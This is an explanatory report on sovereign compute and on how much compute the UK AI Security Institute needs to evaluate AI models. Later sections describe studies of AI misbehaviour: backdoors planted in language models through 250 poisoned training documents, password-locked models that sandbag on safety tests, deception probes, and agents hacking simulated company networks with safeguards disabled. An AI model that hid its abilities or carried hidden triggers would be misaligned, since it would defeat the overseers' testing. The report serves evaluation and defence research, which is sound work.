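# Sovereign Compute and the Independent Evaluation and Security of AI

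## What sovereign compute is and why evaluators might need it

Sovereign compute is computing capacity that a state can direct to its own purposes. Compute here means processing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres. Companies need very large amounts of it to build and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Countries are adding compute quickly. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 existing or planned data-centre projects across 123 countries outside the United States, using public sources up to the third quarter of 2024. There were similar numbers of private, public and mixed ventures.

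*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why governments want such capacity: national security, economic competitiveness, models that fit local languages and laws, and more influence over international rules. Another reason is safety. A few governments run public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and some officials argue that these bodies need computing capacity guaranteed by their own governments.

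### One model, from training to public use

Suppose a company in California wants to build a new language model. To train it, the company uses many thousands of chips to process an enormous body of text. A program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. After some weeks or months, the company stops training and has a file of these numbers, called the model's weights. Despite the effort that went into it, the file would fit on a few ordinary disks. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

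Inference means running the finished model. When a user types a question, the chips process it using the model's weights, and the model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each answer costs very little, but serving millions of users is expensive. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the UK government expects inference to make up most of the demand for AI compute.

The company then decides how the public can access the model. A closed model's weights stay on servers run by the company and a few chosen hosts, and customers can only send requests to a remote service. For an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model, and the company cannot take it back.

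Before release, the company may also let outsiders examine the model in pre-deployment testing. How much they can learn depends on their access. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, usually while the model runs on the company's own chips. White-box access also exposes the weights and the activity inside the model, so the tester can look for a hidden ability directly instead of relying on prompts to reveal it. A company can allow white-box testing of a closed model by letting the tester work inside its systems or by providing a copy under security controls. Testers don't need the company's permission to examine an open-weight model this way, but they do need hardware that can run it.

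### Five questions about a data centre

Sovereignty over compute comes in degrees. Tanner and colleagues treat AI sovereignty as a spectrum of ways to strengthen a country's capacity for independent decisions, and they set it apart from self-sufficiency. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, settle on much the same definition. For any particular data centre, how freely a state can decide depends on where the machine stands, who owns it, who operates it, whose law reaches it and who supplies the chips. (A paper from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, works with three of these: territory, the owner's nationality and the chip vendor's nationality.)

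Location matters because a state can enforce its rules most easily within its own territory. The owner decides who gets the capacity. The operator, which may be a different company, runs the machines day to day and can keep records of their use or cut off a customer's access.

The question about law is separate because governments also claim authority over their own companies abroad. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, give the example of the US Cloud Act of 2018, which lets American law enforcement issue warrants for data that American companies hold, wherever the data centre is. Several governments can therefore claim authority over the same data centre. Richardson and colleagues add that such a claim does not guarantee control, which depends on the government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

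Chip supply can matter even before a country has a supercomputer. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first one because of American export controls on chips from Nvidia, the dominant designer.

Two data centres show how much the answers can differ. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is in China, belongs to a Chinese company and runs on that company's own Ascend chips, so every answer is roughly "China", although Huawei's chip production depends partly on foreign memory. The site is also small by frontier standards. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts its capacity at 7% of that of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

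LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, is a more mixed case. It belongs to a joint undertaking of European governments, so Finland shares the machine it hosts. LUMI's 11,912 AI chips come from AMD, an American company. The UK is in a similar position. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two publicly funded supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Government Technology's *Compute roadmap to boost AI* lists Nvidia, HPE, Dell and Intel, all American companies, among the partners delivering AIRR.

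In commercial data centres, the operator may be foreign too. In the catalogue that Richardson and colleagues compiled, American companies operated 18% of the projects outside the United States, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share by value was 56%. These figures are rough because they use investment as a proxy for computing capacity. The researchers also could not identify the operators of projects worth 36% of the total, so the true American share could be much higher.

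American cloud companies have responded to the worry with "sovereign" products. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that Microsoft cannot read the data. Yet Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take the promise as an admission that American jurisdiction still applies, which seems right, because the companies would not need to contest an order that did not apply to them. As Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* explains, the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers, with different standards of European ownership and localisation depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

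### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

The best-known map of AI compute deals with location alone. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues listed every "cloud region" (a cluster of linked data centres that customers can select by place) of six large providers, three American and three Chinese, and noted which Nvidia chips each one offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, 30 of which had at least one region with AI chips. They then sorted countries by the age of the chips:

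- *Compute North* countries hosted the A100 or H100, chips from 2020 and 2023 that suited the training of advanced models. The United States, China and 15 others qualified, the UK among them.
- *Compute South* countries had nothing newer than the V100 of 2017, too slow for serious training but adequate for inference. There were 13, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, and all except Switzerland lay in the Global South.
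- *Compute Desert* countries, the rest of the world, hosted no AI chips from these providers.

These labels can mislead, because the census counted regions but not the chips in them. It also left out Google's in-house chips, private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland therefore falls into the Desert despite hosting the LUMI supercomputer. So does the United Arab Emirates, which the UK's roadmap listed less than two years later among the countries building AI campuses of more than a gigawatt.

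Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and domestic production data, is the closest measure of how AI compute is currently divided between countries. Of the compute added since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. An older estimate, Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15% as of May 2025, but it measured the performance of known chip clusters, so the two Chinese figures do not show a decline. Smuggling makes any Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total compute through 2025.

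Ownership of AI compute is at least as concentrated as its geography. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world total.

### What a government evaluator does

A government evaluator tests AI models for abilities and weaknesses that bear on public safety, such as whether a model can help someone attack a computer network or how easily a user can talk it out of its safeguards. Developers also run such tests, but when the UK set up its evaluator in 2023, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that this was not enough because developers' own research followed no common standard of quality. It added that only governments can run national security evaluations, which require very sensitive knowledge.

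That body has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and employs more than 100 technical staff. AISI says it tests leading systems before and after release, informs the UK and allied governments about emerging risks, and researches remedies. It also publishes some of its testing software for others to use, including the Inspect toolkit.

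The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It also began as an AI Safety Institute and changed its name in June 2025. Most of the leading closed models come from American companies, so AISI mainly deals with foreign firms and CAISI with firms under its own government's jurisdiction.

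### The claim and its four links

The UK government argued for linking compute to evaluation in its July 2025 roadmap, which guaranteed AISI a dedicated share of public computing capacity. It wrote that AISI's role requires the institute to operate "independently, flexibly, and at scale", with reliable compute inside "trusted environments". The roadmap's general reasons for sovereign infrastructure were to protect sensitive data, direct resources toward national priorities, and withstand global instability and disrupted supply chains.

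Others have made versions of the same argument. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, published the same month, warned that without sufficient infrastructure the UK could rapidly lose its ability to use AI securely. A discussion that Duke University wrote up, which considered poorer countries, named exclusion as one risk of the global divide in compute, meaning that researchers and governments that cannot afford compute cannot build, test or audit AI systems.

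For national machines to give a country independent testing, four things have to be true together.

1. **There is enough compute.** The evaluator's share of the machines has to cover the tests it wants to run. Most of this is inference, but some research involves training as well. AISI has used Isambard-AI for a study of data poisoning (the planting of harmful material in a model's training data), a joint project with the developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, as the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* recounts.
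2. **There is a model to run on it.** The roadmap's sentence about AISI takes this for granted. AISI itself lists early access to leading models as a resource separate from its priority on public supercomputers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas the weights of a closed one reach a national machine only if the developer agrees to send them.
3. **There is a secure place to run it.** Two parties have secrets at stake: the developer wants to protect its weights, and the evaluator its tests, some of which may draw on classified knowledge. In *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information, the UK government asked industry how it assesses the risks to weights and sensitive data in AI data centres and what technology could reduce them.
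4. **No outsider can interfere.** A foreign government, a supplier, an operator or the developer under test might be able to halt the work, watch it or influence the result. How far each could do so depends on the answers to the five questions about the data centre.

Many advocates of sovereign compute also separately claim that hosting compute gives a country influence over the companies that develop AI. According to the University of Bristol, Oliver Ilott, a senior UK official, has argued that investment in hardware will earn the country a seat at the global table. The UK's technology secretary made a broader case in a speech to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, warning that nations that fail to master AI risk losing control over their security and economic future (Caithness Business, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*). *The Compute Coalition*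 (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) extends the argument to alliances. It argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time in which to pull ahead.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe how the influence might work. A state with training-grade chips on its territory could forbid a training run until the developer had submitted its algorithms and data for an audit. A state whose chips suit only inference could still decide which finished systems run locally, though it would have less say over how companies build them. The state could use either power without testing anything on the machines itself, but it would need leverage, the ability to change another party's decision by granting or withholding something that party cannot easily replace. Much therefore depends on what a developer would lose by taking its work to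 another country.

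## How much computing an evaluation needs

AISI has published token counts and costs for some of its tests, which makes it possible to estimate how much compute an evaluator needs. Most of the figures come from tests of hacking ability, where the newest models can work on a single task for many hours.

### From one task to a total

Tests of this kind examine agents. An agent is a model that receives a goal, then repeatedly issues a command to a computer, reads the result and decides what to do next. In a capture-the-flag task, a standard exercise in computer security, the goal is to find secret text inside a deliberately vulnerable system.

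The evaluator first sets up a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run commands without harming anything outside it. On each turn, software sends the model a record of the attempt so far, and the model writes its next command. The attempt ends when the agent succeeds, stops making progress or reaches its token budget, the cap on tokens the model may process. Because the same model can fail a task once and succeed the next time, the evaluator repeats each task several times.

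The token count includes both what the model reads and what it writes, and the model rereads the record on every turn. If the record averages 100,000 tokens, 500 turns use 50 million tokens, though the model may have written only a small fraction of them.

Grading is cheap when a program can check the result, for instance by comparing the text the agent found with the real flag. Open-ended answers need a person or a second model to grade them, which adds to the bill. Leaving grading aside, the arithmetic is:

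total tokens = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt

cost = total tokens × price per token

The evaluator chooses the three numbers in the first line. Tokens per attempt is the hardest to choose, because too small a budget makes the model look weaker than it is.

### Why a capped test gives only a lower bound

Suppose an agent attempts a task three times and would succeed after 2 million, 12 million and 40 million tokens respectively. An evaluator with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt would record one success in three, while a budget of 50 million would be enough to record all three.

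A capability curve shows this effect by plotting the success rate against the token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's main paper on the subject, define the curve as follows. For attempt i, let sᵢ be the best score the agent reaches and kᵢ the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score. The average score over N attempts with budget B is then:

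S(B) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × [kᵢ ≤ B]

The bracket equals 1 if the agent succeeded within the budget and 0 if it did not. A larger budget can only add successes, so the curve never falls. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

This definition is generous in that it credits an agent for any correct answer along the way, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs where the agent got no feedback, success rates fell on most of their test sets. This matters less for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

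### What happened when AISI raised the budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes a joint study with Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks with far more compute than evaluators normally allowed: 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra compute than older ones did.

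AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens multiplies the budget by 20. To get the same gain again, an evaluator would need to multiply it by another 20, to 1 billion tokens per attempt.

McFadyen and colleagues then tested whether this held outside hacking. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), with ten attempts at each task. In half the attempts, the agent got automatic feedback on whether its answer was right. They added AISI's existing results from two hacking benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only two models were tested on all seven. The table gives the average gain from raising each public benchmark's usual budget.

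| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Raised to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
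| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. Compute also matters on the two software benchmarks, despite their small gains in the table. AISI's mid-2026 research summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. The usual budgets for these benchmarks can already reach that range, so most of the benefit comes before the table's starting point.

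HealthBench is the exception, as all six models stopped improving on it within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. Even so, splitting the same total budget into ten separate attempts and counting the best one raised the average success rate on HealthBench from 50% to 78%.

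In hacking, the agents did keep benefiting from longer attempts. All ten models that took AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and AISI says the latest models improved further with more than 100 million.

### Longer tasks and steeper trends

Computing budgets also affect estimates of how fast AI is advancing. Evaluators often express an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. AISI calls such measures inexact because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

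The best models in the mid-2026 study had a horizon of roughly two hours on AISI's hacking tasks, at an 80% chance of success, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the horizon was about 14 hours. For models released over the preceding year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. This matters for planning because if horizons double every 4.7 months, a trend 60% steeper would double them about every three months.

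AISI also compared the time each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Tokens grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between roughly 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and week-long work billions. These round figures rise faster than the fitted power law. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so if an hour-long task takes 5 million tokens, the power law implies that a week-long one should take at most 200 million. Two other results that AISI cites also suggest that billions is a high estimate. Models needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens to complete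 *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. In a test by Epoch AI, a model used up to 1 billion tokens on software that would have taken an engineer weeks to rebuild. Still, the power law describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, and an evaluator also needs tokens for longer successes and for failures.

### The December 2026 network test

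In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, a simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports two OpenAI models' results on the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

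Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports on a test in which AI agents had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

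Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer model did the same job for less than half the money. A limited token budget can also hide what a model is able to do. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts used 73.1 million tokens or more, so a budget of 50 million would have turned those successes into failures.

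AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A configuration mistake also let the agents reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. Without that mistake, the agents would probably have needed more tokens, so the intended test may cost more than $168.

Even so, compute was probably a small part of the cost. Twelve attempts at the median price come to about $2,000. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the simulation with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

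### What the bill comes to

In a large evaluation of one model, an agent might attempt each of 100 tasks 10 times and process up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Over all 1,000 attempts, it would process up to 50 billion tokens.

In the March study, AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with a 50-million-token limit, and never more than $60. (Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.) At $10 per attempt, the whole evaluation costs $10,000, and even at $60 it would cost only $60,000.

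Newer models may cost more. No single list price fits a whole attempt, because developers usually charge different rates for input and output and discount input the model has already processed. The December test gives a more useful current figure of $168 for 73.1 million tokens, or about $2.30 per million. At that rate, the 50-billion-token evaluation would cost $115,000. The equivalent for March is 20 cents per million, which is a minimum because attempts that ended early used fewer tokens than the limit.

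AISI says it receives £66 million a year, about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The table compares the example with two versions that use longer tasks. All three use 100 tasks and 10 attempts. The last column uses the December price.

| Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | Cost at $0.20 per million | Cost at $2.30 per million | Share of AISI's annual funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 50 billion | $10,000 | $115,000 | 0.1% |
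| 1 billion | 1 trillion | $200,000 | $2.3 million | 2.7% |
| 5 billion | 5 trillion | $1 million | $11.5 million | 13% |

AISI can easily afford the evaluation in the first row. Even if every token cost $10 per million, with no discounts, the bill would be only $500,000. But testing ten models on week-long tasks, at 5 billion tokens per attempt, would cost $115 million. That is more than AISI's annual funding, which also has to cover staff. An evaluator could use fewer long tasks, and prices may also fall, as the difference between the two Astra models suggests.

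Time could become a constraint before money does. At the speed of GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt, 1 billion tokens would take about nine days and 5 billion about six weeks. Running attempts in parallel shortens the whole evaluation, but not any single attempt. If a developer gave outside evaluators two weeks with a model before release, they could not finish the longest tasks, however much hardware they had.

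### Spending less on each answer

Evaluators can save compute by having the model attempt tasks fewer times. Traditionally, they set the same number of attempts for every task in advance and run them all, even if the result becomes clear earlier. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced optstop, a free tool that continually updates its estimate of the model's success rate and the uncertainty range around it. The tool stops testing when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, it completes the planned number of attempts.

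*Knowing When to Stop*, the accompanying paper, reports that in an evaluation with 200 questions and 10 attempts at each, the method removed between 57% and 97% of the 2,000 planned attempts, leaving between 60 and 860. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv and colleagues (2026) used another method to cut the computing needed for a ranking of image-and-text models by up to 80%.

If even the smallest of AISI's savings carried over to the 5-trillion-token evaluation, its cost would fall from $11.5 million to about $5 million. The savings may not carry over, because the test sets AISI names cover mathematics, science questions and writing, and those tasks are much shorter than a simulated network attack. Stopping early is also risky when success is rare, since a single successful attack may be what the evaluator needs to find. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated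 success rate drops below 1%.

The tool does not reduce the number of tokens within an attempt. To limit those tokens, Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If two of ten $10 attempts succeed, the cost per success is $50. As the budget per attempt grows, this figure falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for estimating what an attack would cost an ordinary criminal. A government concerned about well-funded attackers would have to test with larger budgets. AISI is also working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs.

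### Whose chips do the work

These sums show that a serious evaluator needs money and reliable access to a lot of inference, but not that it has to own the chips. A closed model normally stays on machines its developer chooses, and the price per token already covers the hardware and electricity.

Other public bodies buy inference this way on a similar scale. Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month through OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. The 50-billion-token evaluation would use a sixth of that. Even the public-benchmark experiment by McFadyen and colleagues made almost 24,000 attempts and could have used at most about 330 billion tokens, and most attempts ended well before their limit.

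Guaranteed capacity is a stronger argument for sovereign compute than cost, because evaluators are often in a hurry. Running all 1,000 attempts in the example at once, at the speed seen in December, would take about 4.7 billion tokens an hour for ten or eleven hours, more than ten times NATO's average rate in its busiest month. For a closed model, however, only the developer or its cloud host can guarantee capacity, unless the developer agrees to install the model on a national machine.

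Money alone would not have been enough for the December test either, because only OpenAI could supply the versions of the models that AISI used, which lacked the cyber safeguards OpenAI builds into its public ones.

The evaluator does need some computing of its own. When AISI released its Engineering Playbook in June 2026, it listed sandboxes for running untrusted code, a system for managing and auditing calls to model providers, and compute to host models. The sandboxes mostly need ordinary servers, which an evaluator can rent. McFadyen and colleagues stored the sandbox files for the two software benchmarks in a private registry on Amazon's cloud and used an OpenAI model to grade the written answers on two other benchmarks.

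An evaluator that wants to test an open-weight model without a commercial provider has to run it on AI chips it controls, such as those in Isambard-AI. The number of tokens then determines how much of the machine the test occupies and for how long.

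## What a country can test on its own machines

An evaluator that has a model's weights and the chips to run them can privately run the tests it would otherwise buy from a remote service. It can also retrain the model, record its internal activity, and build deliberately flawed models to check whether its tests catch the flaws. The most capable models are closed, so the value of this work depends partly on whether results from open-weight models carry over to them.

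### What the weights add

A privately hosted model returns no data to its provider, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out, so the test stays secret. The provider also cannot change or withdraw the model, so an evaluator can rerun last year's model beside this year's under the same conditions.

Holding the weights also allows unrestricted fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of chosen examples. Developers teach their models to refuse harmful requests, and an evaluator may want to know how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to undo that. Some developers sell fine-tuning of closed models as a remote service, but the customer cannot see how it works. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5-turbo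 and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on harmful examples. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more examples than Llama 3.1 before it misbehaved, but the researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

Researchers need white-box access to look inside a model, which a remote service does not normally give. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that tends to accompany deception.

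The most demanding work is training models with known defects. One group of researchers builds a hidden defect into a model, and another tries to find it with the usual tests. The first group knows what the defect is, so it can score the tests, which nobody can do with a commercial model whose defects are unknown. This work requires control over training, sometimes from the start, and remote services do not offer that.

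### Isambard-AI

AISI uses Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer, for this sort of research. The machine has about 5,400 Grace Hopper chips, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI chip of the same generation as Nvidia's H100. It draws about 5 megawatts, 0.5% of what a gigawatt AI campus would use.

Its theoretical peak is 21 AI exaFLOPS, or 21 billion billion low-precision calculations per second. That figure is for 8-bit numbers and a technique that skips zeros, each of which doubles the peak. Model training often uses 16-bit numbers and no skipping, which lowers the peak to about 5.3 billion billion.

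AISI has worked on the machine since the earliest pilots, according to the abstract of a talk by AISI's Jason Gwartz in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's draft programme for *Isambard Summit 2026*. Its jobs range from daily interactive coding to large training and fine-tuning runs, and AI coding agents have sped the work up. AISI has to share the machine with other users, which the University of Bristol says include a company running inference and another building biological models for Alzheimer's research.

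Running even a very large open-weight model would occupy little of Isambard-AI. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights), a model with one trillion parameters fills 1,000 gigabytes. The AI chip in each Grace Hopper has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so:

1,000 ÷ 96 = 10.4, which means 11 chips

Isambard-AI groups its chips in fours, so in practice the model would take three groups. Those 12 chips are 0.2% of the machine, and they would leave about 150 gigabytes of memory for the text the model is working on. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, is larger. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would need 30 chips at the same precision.

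Fine-tuning takes more memory, because the software must also store the planned adjustment to every parameter and a running record of earlier adjustments. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 167 chips for the trillion-parameter model. Other methods use less memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added parameters.

A country therefore does not need a national supercomputer to run a leading open-weight model privately. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) uses $4 an hour as the approximate market price of an H100, so 12 chips would cost about $48 an hour. With more chips, an evaluator could run many copies of the model at once and finish sooner, but the stronger reason to have thousands of chips is to train models.

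### Planting a flaw in the training data

AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute had to do a great deal of training for their study of data poisoning. In the study, Souly and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents an attacker must add to a model's training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. In this case, the phrase made the model produce gibberish. Anthropic explains that earlier studies were small partly because training models from scratch takes so much compute.

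The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model of any size they tested, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them, even though the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

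Isambard-AI's role in the study is less clear than the government's account suggests. According to the University of Bristol, a senior UK official cited the study as AISI work on the machine. Souly and colleagues acknowledge using Isambard-AI but do not say which runs used it. Some further experiments, on a 6.9-billion-parameter model called Pythia, used Baskerville, a University of Birmingham computer. Javier Rando of Anthropic conducted the 72 from-scratch runs with advice from two Anthropic colleagues, so those runs may well have used the company's own chips.

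Isambard-AI could have handled them. The usual estimate of training compute is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The model performs about two calculations per parameter to process each token, and the training program performs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, that comes to about 2 × 10²² calculations.

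No machine runs at its peak for long, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100 achieves 34% of its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion calculations per second. At that efficiency, 5,400 chips perform about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. The table applies this rate to four training jobs.

| Training job | Calculations | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
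|---|---|---|
| Largest poisoned model | 2 × 10²² | 3 hours |
| All 72 models in the poisoning study | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.6 days |
| Smallest run that California's frontier AI law covers | 10²⁶ | 21 months |
| Hypothetical frontier model: 1 trillion parameters, 100 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁶ | 10.5 years |

The frontier model in the last row is hypothetical because the leading developers do not publish the size of their training runs. Many models now use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these the formula counts only the parameters used. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut the times by up to half. Even then, the frontier model would occupy the whole national machine for more than five years, and AISI has only a share of it. With a tenth of the chips, the 72 poisoned models would take 16 days and the frontier model about a century.

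Isambard-AI can support serious experiments on small models, but it is far too small to reproduce a frontier model. A British evaluator that wants to examine a frontier model has to get the weights from somebody else.

### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

Capability tests rely on the model performing as well as it can. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could pass a safety test and show its real ability only after release. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested whether evaluators would notice.

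A red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password, which let the researchers verify that the models still had the ability. One of the two, Cedar, underperformed on many subjects by imitating the answers of a much smaller model, including its mistakes. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks. The remaining three models did not hide their abilities, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of an argument, to make them look suspicious.

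A blue team, which was not told which models were underperforming, then had 160 person-hours to find them. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but it could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. For each test, it trained a model on a single correct worked answer and checked whether the score rose. Cedar's scores jumped, which showed that it had been underperforming. The team still got only two of the five right, partly because it ran out of time before trying this with Oak on the hacking tasks. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

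Counting the follow-up experiments, the study covered ten detection methods. Those that relied only on the model's text did worst, because Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weaker model's honest mistakes. Probes did better and correctly indicated deception in Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to the harmless double negatives. Fine-tuning worked best, restoring the full performance of both underperforming models. However, it sometimes improved an honest model too, and one gained 10 points on a set of science questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune a model on the task to remove any underperformance, whether or not anyone can prove it was there.

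This is the best evidence that deeper access changes what an evaluator can find. The Isambard Summit abstract for a talk on the study also says that the more effective methods need deep access, which outside evaluators often lack. AISI scheduled that talk alongside Gwartz's introduction to its work on Isambard-AI, so the study probably used that machine for at least some of its runs. The study involved only one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often each method would succeed.

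### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Isambard-AI's role is much clearer in AISI's October 2026 study of biology models, because it is the only computer Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge. They examined protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers of some open-weight biology models have tried to prevent this by removing data on viruses before training.

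To measure how well that works, the researchers trained 23 models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They trained some on the full set of proteins and others on data from which they had removed viral proteins by one of four rules. The narrowest rule removed only proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, 0.1% of the data, while the broadest removed every viral protein and its close relatives, 4.8%. By the formula above, training all 23 models would take a little under four hours on the whole of Isambard-AI.

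Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. In one test, the researchers compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings match perfectly. For viral proteins, going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation by 0.20 without filtering, but by only 0.07 when filtering removed all viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, it raised the correlation by 0.23 with or without filtering.

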